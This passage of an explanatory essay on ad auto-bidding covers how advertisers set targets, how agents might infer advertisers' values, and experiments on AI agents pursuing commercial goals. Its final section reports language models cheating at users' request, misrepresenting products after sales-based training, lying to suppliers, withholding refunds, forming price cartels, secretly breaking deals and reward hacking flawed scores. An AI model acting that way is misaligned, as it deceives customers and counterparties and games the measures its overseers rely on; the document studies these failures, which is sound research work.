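All of these models assume that the software has an accurate value for each ad. In Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, the values never change and each agent can work out what any other bid would have earned. A real bidder has to predict conversions, often from data that includes fake leads and sales the ads did not cause. An advertiser may then have a reason to adjust its target that has nothing to do with its rivals. If the ads caused only 30% of the sales credited to them, and each sale they caused is worth $40, a shop should pay no more than $12 per credited sale. The $12 target understates what a sale is worth, but it corrects for the credited sales that the ads did not cause.

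The models also assume that the auction rules stay the same. As Li and Tang note, Google moved part of AdSense, its service for placing ads on other companies' websites, from second-price to first-price auctions in November 2021, but did not change the auctions for AdSense's search and shopping ads. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) finds that even an advertiser interested in profit may prefer to report a target if it fears that the platform will change the rules afterward. This fear seems reasonable, since an advertiser that reveals what a conversion is worth also reveals how much more it could pay.

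The most doubtful assumption is that bidders reach an equilibrium. Li and Tang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium in second-price markets with targets is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method for finding one probably doesn't exist. Real bidders may never settle into the patterns the proofs describe. The models' bidders are also simpler than some real ones. Uniform bidding is still a standard assumption, for instance in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026).

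For most advertisers, setting a deliberately false target looks like a gamble. To choose a profitable lie, an advertiser would need to know its rivals' limits and how their software responds. It can't easily find out by experiment, because Li and Tang show that A/B tests in these markets are often biased. Most of the evidence that lying is profitable comes from proofs and simulations with two bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the effect on a platform's revenue to be smaller, though not clearly small, when many advertisers compete.

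### What a stated target reveals

Some advertisers have no true number to report because their preferences are more complex than the settings a platform offers. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) study such advertisers in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*. For example, an advertiser may value each extra click a little less than the one before. It has to choose the budget or maximum bid that leads to the result it likes best, given its rivals' choices.

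Suppose two advertisers want the same kind of ad space in a first-price auction, and both set only a budget. Their bidders spend both budgets in full and split the space in proportion to what they spend. Against a rival that spends $1,000, an advertiser needs $9,000 to get 90% of the space and $99,000 to get 99%. A company with $99,000 available might sensibly enter $9,000, so its stated budget would reflect what the last tenth of the space was worth to it, not how much it could spend.

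Feng and colleagues find that this game can have several equilibria, or none in which every advertiser sticks to one choice. When such an equilibrium exists, it achieves at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare, a measure based on what advertisers are truly willing to pay. This guarantee depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can set only a maximum bid, the losses can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. Simple instructions can therefore work tolerably well for the market as a whole even when they poorly reflect what each advertiser wants.

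To infer what its principal wants, an agent has to consider what effect the principal expected the reported number to have. A reported value of $1 may come from a user who values the item at 40 cents. A target CPA of $10 set before August 2026 may come from an advertiser that kept a tight budget and expected to pay $5. If that advertiser has since changed the target to $5, it may still want the same thing. The auction type, the budget and the date of the setting are relevant evidence.

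An agent that correctly infers the advertiser's true value can still take the wrong action. If the 40-cent user's agent worked out the true value and bid accordingly, it would lose the auctions that the exaggeration was meant to win. An advertiser could instead tell the truth to an agent built on a language model and let it choose what to report to the platform's bidder. But the agent would have to predict how rivals' software will respond, which the learning agents in these papers never attempt. If every advertiser used such an agent, they could all end up like the two firms that both reported $48.

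## How can an agent work out what its advertiser values?

An advertiser's target is only one piece of evidence about its goal. The advertiser may also have bid for ads before, or accepted some suggestions and rejected others. It probably chose its target with a particular market in mind, and it can usually answer questions. To learn from any of this, an agent has to assume something about how the advertiser makes decisions.

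### Inferring a value from past bids

Suppose an advertiser paid $100 for 100 clicks last week. A higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser chose well, the extra 50 clicks were worth at most the extra $100, so a click is worth at most $2. Bidding less would have saved $60 and lost 40 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1.50. The average price of $1 per click would have understated what a click is worth to the advertiser.

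Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, turn this reasoning into a general method. Older methods assumed that every bidder had already found its best response to all the others. Theirs assumes only that the advertiser has little regret compared with the best single bid in hindsight. Let ΔP be the change in clicks from switching to some other bid, and ΔC the change in cost. If a click is worth v and the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then for every other bid:

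*v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε*

In the example, the higher bid gives 50v ≤ 100 + ε and the lower bid gives −40v ≤ −60 + ε. The value of a click, v, is therefore between $1.50 − ε/40 and $2 + ε/50.

| Regret allowed | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| $10 | $1.25 | $2.20 |
| $20 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| $60 | $0.00 | $3.20 |

If the advertiser may have made mistakes worth $60, its bids don't even show that it wanted the clicks.

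Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing, all in the same industry. The advertisers changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, so they were probably using software. For about 30% of their ads, the bids were consistent with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret that could explain the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The advertisers typically bid about 60% of the inferred value of a click.

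Nobody could check that 60% figure, because the data did not include the advertisers' true values. The figure also depends on knowing how the auction sets prices. Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, infer values differently. They simulate bidders that learn, and adjust those bidders' values until the simulated bids match the real ones. In one test, where the true values ranged from 0.25 to 2.25, the average error was 0.006 when they correctly assumed a second-price auction and 0.26 when they wrongly assumed a first-price one.

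Chen and colleagues note that Microsoft's documentation does not explicitly state its pricing rule, and that bidders in their own second-price simulations did not bid below their values. But these simulations had only one ad space for sale. When a page has several, bidders can gain by bidding below their values even under second-price rules, so the simulation result doesn't contradict the one from Bing.

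### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the method because they had assigned the values themselves. They recruited 120 people and divided them into groups of five, who bid against each other in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups bid in truthful auctions, where bidding one's exact value is always best, and the other half bid in the kind of second-price auction common in search advertising.

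Like Jalaly and colleagues, Nisan and Noti picked the value that minimized each player's regret. In the truthful auctions, the typical error was 23%, and averaging a player's bids worked equally well. In the other auctions, the typical error was 26%. Two methods that assume an equilibrium had errors of 29% and 31% there, though only the 31% error was significantly worse.

The errors were systematic. Players with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value lost less than 6%. A low-value player who bids sensibly mostly gets the worst ad spaces, and many such players seem to have kept trying to win. Their overbidding inflated the method's estimates of their values, which in the second-price auctions averaged 137% of the true value for the lowest-value players. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so these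 players were no less able than the others.

An agent that used this method for a small shop with rich competitors could make the same error and then overbid for the shop. Nisan and Noti reduced the error by averaging all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret. This doesn't require knowing anyone's true value.

### When the advertiser no longer bids

The method has a more basic problem today, because bids placed by an automated bidder reveal only what the advertiser told the software to do. An agent would have to study the advertiser's choice of budget or target instead.

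The same inequality applies to budgets. In the earlier example of a campaign with a loose target, $1,000 bought 200 conversions, $2,250 bought 300 and $4,000 bought 400. An advertiser that chose $2,250 and had no regrets must value a conversion at $12.50 to $17.50. An advertiser that chose $1,000 should value it at no more than $12.50.

But the second advertiser may have chosen $1,000 because it had no more cash. The agent would then conclude that it cared little about growth, even if a conversion was worth $30 to it. The agent also has to know what the other budgets would have bought. The platform can estimate this by rerunning past auctions, as Jalaly and colleagues did with Zillow's data, but an outside agent can't see what rivals bid.

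### Learning from accepted and rejected plans

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by showing the advertiser the likely results of a plan and seeing whether the advertiser accepts it. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2021) designed such a system in *We Know What You Want* for Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Advertisers could choose from only a few objectives, such as clicks or total sales, but many wanted a mixture.

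The system describes a campaign's results as a list of numbers, v₁ to vₙ, such as views, clicks and sales. It describes the advertiser's preferences as a list of weights, w₁ to wₙ. The advertiser is assumed to want the largest possible value of:

*w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ*

The choice of weights has a large effect on results. In a simulation with Taobao's data, a campaign that aimed for views brought in only 68% of the sales of one that aimed for sales, while the sales campaign got 74% of the views of the views campaign. If an advertiser that cares only about views and sales prefers the views campaign, then gaining the other 26% of views must matter more to it than losing 32% of sales. A single choice like this narrows the range of possible weights but doesn't determine them exactly.

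The system doesn't know the weights, so it learns them in a loop:

1. A neural network guesses the weights from the campaign's details and the advertiser's past choices.
2. A bidding program finds the best plan for those weights, and a simulator predicts its results.
3. The advertiser sees the plan and the predicted results, and accepts or rejects them.
4. The network adjusts its guesses to fit the answer.

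Guo and colleagues assume that advertisers accept a plan more often when its weighted total is higher. If the network always offered the plan it rated highest, it might never produce evidence that an advertiser wanted something else. The researchers therefore treat the choice of plan as a bandit problem, in which the software has to balance using past results against trying new options. They randomly switch off part of the network each time so that its estimates vary. This approximates Thompson sampling, the method that Waisman and colleagues used to learn the effects of ads.

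In a simulation of 2,000 rounds, advertisers accepted 31% more plans from the best version of the system than from one that guessed the weights at random. That version switched off 40% of the network. With 80% switched off, the system experimented too much to use what it had learned.

These simulated advertisers suited the system because Guo and colleagues calculated their preferences from features available to the network, and made them more likely to accept a plan the closer it was to their ideal. The simulation therefore shows that the system can find preferences of this form, but not that real advertisers have such preferences.

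Taobao tested an earlier prototype on real advertisers for two weeks in May 2020, but the prototype ranked its suggestions by fixed rules and did not learn anyone's preferences. Advertisers who had it spent 1.2% more than the control group, and the value of purchases rose by 4.3%. Guo and colleagues take the extra spending as a sign of satisfaction, but it is also extra revenue for Alibaba, which chose the rules.

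Advertisers adopted only 4.5% of the prototype's suggested bids and 3.8% of its suggested audiences. A system that learned from these answers would learn mostly from refusals, and an advertiser may refuse because it is busy or doesn't trust the forecast. Another limitation is that if the list of results includes credited sales but not incremental ones, no set of weights can represent a preference for sales that the ads caused.

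### Treating the target as evidence

Research on automated bidding usually takes the advertiser's target as given. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) assumes that a conversion is worth exactly the target CPA to the advertiser, which simplifies the mathematics. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) treats the advertiser's cost limits as fixed constraints.

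An objective written with certain situations in mind may fail in others. Writing about AI systems in general, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a system should treat its objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and work out which goals would have made that objective a sensible choice in the situations the designer had considered.

In terms of advertising, Bayes' rule gives:

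*P(goal | target) ∝ P(target | goal, home market) × P(goal)*

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the agent saw the target. The term before it is larger when the target would have served that goal well in the home market. In the paper, this term is proportional to exp(β × the value achieved there), where β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. If β is zero, the agent learns nothing about the goal from the target.

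Suppose a language-learning app sets a target CPA of $40 per sign-up at home, where 80% of people who sign up go on to pay. It then gives an agent the same target for a new country, where only 40% will pay. The app might value sign-ups themselves at $40 each, perhaps because it also earns money from showing ads to its users. Or it might value only paying subscribers, at $50 each, which makes a sign-up at home worth $40 (80% of $50). It could also value every sign-up at $60.

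Suppose the bidder never pays more than the target for a sign-up, so the best target is what a sign-up is worth. Suppose too that the app chose between $20, $40 and $60, with an 80% chance of picking the best target for its home market and a 10% chance of picking each of the others.

| Possible goal | Probability before | Chance of choosing $40 | Probability after | Worth of a sign-up in the new country |
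|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups at $40 | 50% | 80% | 61% | $40 |
| Paying subscribers at $50 | 30% | 80% | 36% | $20 |
| Sign-ups at $60 | 20% | 10% | 3% | $60 |

The target nearly rules out the third goal. It doesn't help the agent choose between the first two, because both would have led to the same target at home. The ratio of their probabilities is still five to three.

The agent's best next step depends on how much risk it accepts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each extra dollar it is willing to pay brings in 20 more sign-ups. The average column below also includes the small chance that a sign-up is worth $60.

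| Agent's approach | Most it pays per sign-up | Gain if the app wants sign-ups at $40 | Gain if it wants paying subscribers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the $40 target | $40.00 | $16,000 | $0 | $10,667 |
| Uses the average worth | $33.33 | $15,556 | $2,222 | $11,111 |
| Plans for the worst case | $20.00 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $9,333 |

The worst-case approach protects the app if it wants paying subscribers but earns less on average than taking the target literally.

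Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning for their own tests in a simple grid world called Lavaland. A designer who prefers dirt paths to grass writes an objective for a robot that has to reach a destination. The map the designer has in mind contains no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. A robot that follows the objective literally may cross the lava. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the designer would have written the same objective whether or not lava was dangerous, so it goes around.

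In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a label, and it still avoided lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the three familiar types of terrain. The designer's objective then no longer depended on the raw measurements in a simple way, which made it harder for the robot to tell what it didn't know. A robot that took the objective literally also did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the destination. An agent that sees only "conversions" in a new country has a similar problem, since that category may hide what has changed.

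Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot in Lavaland would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. An advertising agent that planned this way might never try a new audience. The method also fails if the true goal is not among those the agent considers. The app's agent would never consider that the advertiser might want paying subscribers unless someone had listed that goal or the agent had drawn it from its own general knowledge.

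The method assumes that the designer's errors are random and that the agent knows which situations the designer had in mind. The first assumption fails if an advertiser chose a false target to influence its rivals' software, and the second may fail if no one recorded which market an old target was meant for.

Several targets are more informative than one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate objective for each environment and combines them into one estimate of the goal. If the app company had independently set a $20 target for the new country, the probability that it wanted paying subscribers would rise from 36% to 82%.

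### Asking the advertiser

The app could also tell the agent whether it wants sign-ups or subscribers. If the agent knew the answer, it would gain about $12,242 on average, compared with $11,111 for the best approach without asking. Asking is therefore worth about $1,130, much more than a few minutes of a manager's time costs. In a market a hundredth of the size, it would be worth about $11, and the agent should probably proceed without asking.

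*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such exchanges as a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal. This gives the robot a reason to learn the goal and the human a reason to teach it, without either being told to.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 51 cents to the human and a paperclip 49 cents. Two staples are then worth two cents more than one of each. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will conclude that staples are much better and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth $50, which is $4.10 more.

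An advertiser might run a small trial campaign for its agent to learn from. The trial should include every kind of customer the advertiser wants, even if targeting just one kind would earn more during the trial. In simulations of both humans and robots, with 500 randomly generated goals, the robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that performed the task as well as possible.

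An agent can misread its advertiser by assuming that the advertiser is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes a pedagogic human, who acts so as to inform the robot, from a literal one, who simply does the task. It proves that a robot that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake. If a manager left older customers out of a trial campaign only because of a rush, an agent that took the campaign as a lesson might conclude that the company didn't want those customers.

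Agents built on language models can look for the answer in the advertiser's documents, then ask the advertiser in plain words. An investor presentation that reports only paying subscribers would be strong evidence about the app's goal. But documents, like targets, are written at a particular time for a particular audience, and a company may show investors the numbers that make it look best.

The cooperative game assumes that the human knows the goal perfectly and that the robot has no interests of its own. In advertising, a manager may not have decided how much a loyal customer is worth, and an agent that belongs to an ad platform may serve the seller too.

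### Wishes and mistakes

Suppose an agent studies the retailer that put its money into Campaign A, which had a ROAS of 8 and lost $6,800. At least four explanations fit the retailer's behavior:

| What the retailer wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Profit | It mistakes credited sales for sales the ads caused |
| Credited sales | It chooses correctly |
| Nothing in particular | It picks the highest ROAS out of habit |
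| To lose money | It trusts the same reports and picks the campaign that seems worst for this goal |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper splits a person's behavior into a goal and a "planner", which is everything that leads from the goal to actions, including biases and errors. For any behavior and any goal, some planner would produce that behavior from that goal. An agent that knows only the behavior therefore can't rule out any goal. Whatever the agent does, there is some goal for which its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half that of the worst possible choice.

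More observations don't solve this, because all four explanations could still predict every choice the retailer makes, even across a hundred markets. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The second and third rows need little more than a description of what the retailer did. The first row is more complex because it also needs an account of how the retailer misunderstands its reports. The last row is about as complex as the first, although it has the opposite goal.

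Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. It doesn't mean that people's wishes are unknowable. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs such assumptions too and can't get them from behavior alone.

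Each method for inferring the advertiser's goal relies on an assumption of this kind. The first assumes that advertisers have little regret, and it overestimated the values of players whose regret was high. Regret is also usually calculated from the reported results. An agent that applied the method to Campaign A would infer that credited sales are valuable and keep buying them. The retailer's reply to a proposal could mislead the agent in the same way, because the retailer would accept a plan with a high ROAS.

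The agent could instead show the retailer the results of a holdout and see whether the retailer changes its mind. If the retailer moves its money to Campaign B, the agent has good reason to think the retailer wanted profit all along. This reasoning also assumes that people's choices reflect their wishes better when they are well informed, which most advertisers would probably accept.

Some managers might not move the money, because their bonuses depend on credited sales. Campaign A would then be right for the manager but wrong for the company. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has only one human in its game and mentions groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension.

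Teams within a company often value the same result differently. At the language-learning app, the marketing team might value a sign-up at $60 because it wants growth, while the finance team values it at $20 because it counts only subscription income. If the two teams take turns setting the target, an agent that treats their choices as one person's may settle on $40, which neither team believes is right. Asking the teams would produce two different answers, so the agent also needs to know whose answer counts.

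## What do AI agents do when they are given a commercial goal?

An agent that can't work out what else its principal wants will act on the goal it has. Researchers have studied how the form of that goal affects behavior, though mostly in experiments with dice, simulated customers and vending machines rather than ad budgets. The misconduct began in some experiments with the person giving the instructions, and in others with the software or the way people trained and selected it.

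### Rules, examples and a dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

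| Form of delegation | What the person chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | The number to report after each roll | 95% |
| Rules | The number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of past reports to train the machine on | About 50% |
| A goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that someone who cheats with a rule has to write down the lie, while someone using the dial can get the extra money without doing so.

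The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest. Someone choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time, so the 15% partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. But the main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The dial controlled a simple program that altered the rolls until they reached a chosen total, so this experiment measured what people ask for, not how a language model interprets a goal. To study that interpretation, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words. About a quarter asked for some cheating, similar to the result with rules, and participants requested about as much cheating from human agents as from machines.

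Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task, even though they lost money by refusing. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. When the task was to report income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time.

A return on ad spend (ROAS) target resembles the dial more than the rules, because it specifies a result but not the method. A manager who would never write "say the shoes prevent injuries" might still set an ambitious target for an agent that writes ads, and not read the ads closely. The comparison is limited because the participants knew exactly what cheating meant, the stakes were a few cents, and the language models are several generations old.

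Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing the agents' past reports, and people preferred dishonest agents. An advertiser that hires an agency for its past return on ad spend could likewise choose a dishonest one without knowing it.

### Training a model on what sells

An AI model can learn to be dishonest without being asked if its training rewards dishonesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two small open models that wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronics. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read two pitches for the same product and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. Another version of the training also taught the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. GPT-4o checked the resulting pitches for misrepresentation.

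| Model | Training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |

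One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. In one version of Qwen's training, misrepresentation rose by more than half, but sales hardly improved. The sales results are therefore weak evidence that a model has to mislead customers to win them.

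The changes were larger in the other two tasks. When the models wrote campaign statements for political candidates, disinformation rose by about a quarter on average. When they wrote social media posts about news stories, the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Overall, misconduct increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

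El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, about the same rate as the simulated customers. El and Zou did not test whether people would have bought the product, or returned it after finding that the case was not silicone. An agent that writes many ads and keeps the ones with the most sales goes through a process similar to this training, but it also has a budget, and its customers can complain.

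### Told to make as much money as possible

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business run by a language model, which orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. In early 2025 the better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Current models rarely have that problem, and their conduct is now the more interesting result. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its bank balance after a simulated year, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. Andon Labs, which Petersson co-founded, also runs an "arena" in which several models operate competing machines at the same location.

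In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the Vending-Bench simulation with an average balance of $8,018, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it did not pay. A later version, Opus 4.8, largely stopped deceiving people and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 then returned to some of the old tactics, such as telling a supplier about an invented cheaper offer from a rival. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

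Models in the arena also collude and break deals with each other. A contest reported in July put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to a summary of TechCrunch's report by the Japanese site TechFeed. In one case, Opus 5 ended a deal with Kimi K3 but did not tell it for a week, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices. Agents that buy ads could form cartels too, for instance by agreeing not to bid on searches for each other's brands.

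In the latest results, from September, three newer models did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

| Model | Average final balance, starting from $500 | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy |
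| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

The models differ in much more than honesty, so comparing their balances can't show whether deception pays. Opus 4.8's result could suggest that honesty costs money, but in April GPT-5.5 beat the less honest Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That article relays a post by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5. A better test would run the same model with and without a ban on lying.

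### Real shops and real money

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers in San Francisco, in an experiment called Project Vend, according to IntuitionLabs. By that August, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines run by six different models, with total sales of more than $14,000 before costs, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

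A similar kiosk in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom went broke. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000, and that one agent ran it while another acted as its chief executive. The agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Journalists then talked the kiosk's agent into giving away everything in stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a full-sized store run by AI was also losing money in September.

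Agents took advantage of suppliers and customers in the simulations, but the newsroom agent let its customers exploit it. An advertiser whose agent negotiates for ad space has to worry about both kinds of failure, because the sellers will have much more to gain than the newsroom customers, who got a free PlayStation.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December, is the closest thing to a 2026 field trial of language models running live ad campaigns. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with no human help. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

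All 15 businesses lost money. One called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing.

This ranking is weak evidence of skill at buying ads. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models, because profit over 77 hours includes the cost of finding customers but not the value of those who buy the following week. The test also can't show which sales the ads caused, because it had no holdout and each business had a different product.

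### When cheap agents survive

An advertiser might try several prompts for its agents, drop those with poor results and copy the rest. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of selection affects agents that never learn what the market rewards.

Each simulation had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a short piece of text) an agent produced cost one unit. The researchers replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. A third version removed agents at random, to show the effect of rewording alone.

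| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At the start, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it within about five rounds. In the market where tokens cost money, the surviving agents had instructions that discouraged showing any work, such as "You are a silent calculator". They answered quickly and mostly incorrectly. In eight of ten runs of this market, every agent in the last round descended from the same original agent.

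No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none of them could have planned this. Accuracy fell sharply because models tend to be less accurate when they use fewer tokens. This is close to Goodhart's law, except that the agents themselves were not pursuing the measure.

Suppose the solar company from the earlier example ran 20 agents with different briefs and repeatedly copied the five with the lowest cost per lead. It could end up with briefs that steer money to the seller of bot traffic, even if no brief mentions bots. This is more likely the more closely low costs and bad leads are linked in its market. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked. They used only one model, tuned some settings in a pilot, and did not test a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes.

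One advantage of selecting instructions is that people can read the result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used software that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score on three tasks with flawed scoring. One task gave the model a higher score if it agreed with the delusions of users who trusted AI. The rewritten instructions often described in plain language how to exploit the scoring. Deleting those lines reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the real goal, although it lowered the flawed score.

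In most of these experiments, the software had instructions to look for such tricks, and the model that deleted the lines was looking for a known trick. An advertiser reading an agent's revised brief might not know which trick to look for.

### Agents built to buy ads

Published systems for advertising give language models narrower jobs. *OMS* (Chen, Wang and Takamatsu, 2025) describes a Sony system that chooses keywords for search ads. It optimizes a weighted sum of measures such as clicks, conversions and cost, within a budget. The advertiser can set the weights. If they don't, the system gives more weight to measures that vary more across keywords, but how much a measure varies may have nothing to do with how much the advertiser cares about it.

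The choice of objective clearly affected the results of an offline test for a Sony camera. A version of OMS that aimed only for clicks got 778, compared with 592 for the standard version, but each click cost about 31% more. A version that aimed only for cheap clicks got 451.

OMS also ran live on Google Ads for 30 days in spring 2025, alongside an earlier language-model agent called OKG. Each spent about ¥92,570. OMS was credited with 33 conversions and OKG with 29, so OMS had the lower CPA, ¥2,805 against ¥3,192. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap of four or more conversions over half the time. Google reported the conversions itself, and the test had no group that saw neither set of ads.

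KP-Agent decides which keywords to drop, with profit as its stated objective. In *KP-Agent*, Long, Song and colleagues (2025) tested it on 21 days of records, covering 45 campaigns and 278 keywords, from a pharmaceutical advertiser on Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform. KP-Agent earned between 2.5% and 49% more than four simpler rules, such as dropping the keywords with the fewest clicks per view.

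This was a replay of past data, not a live test. Past records can't show what a keyword would have earned with a larger budget, or which customers would have ordered anyway.

Other researchers have language models set the bids. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Aware Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for LLM-based Auto-Bidding*, present SAGE, a system developed partly at Alibaba. Like other automated bidders, SAGE tries to win as much value as possible within a budget and limits such as a target CPA. It receives the advertiser's limits as text, but the text contains the same numbers that an ordinary automated bidder gets. Two earlier systems, LBM and DecisionLLM, work similarly, and LBM first writes out a plan for its bids. Cai and colleagues tested SAGE on a bidding benchmark and emphasize that it takes much less computation to train than systems that adjust the whole model.

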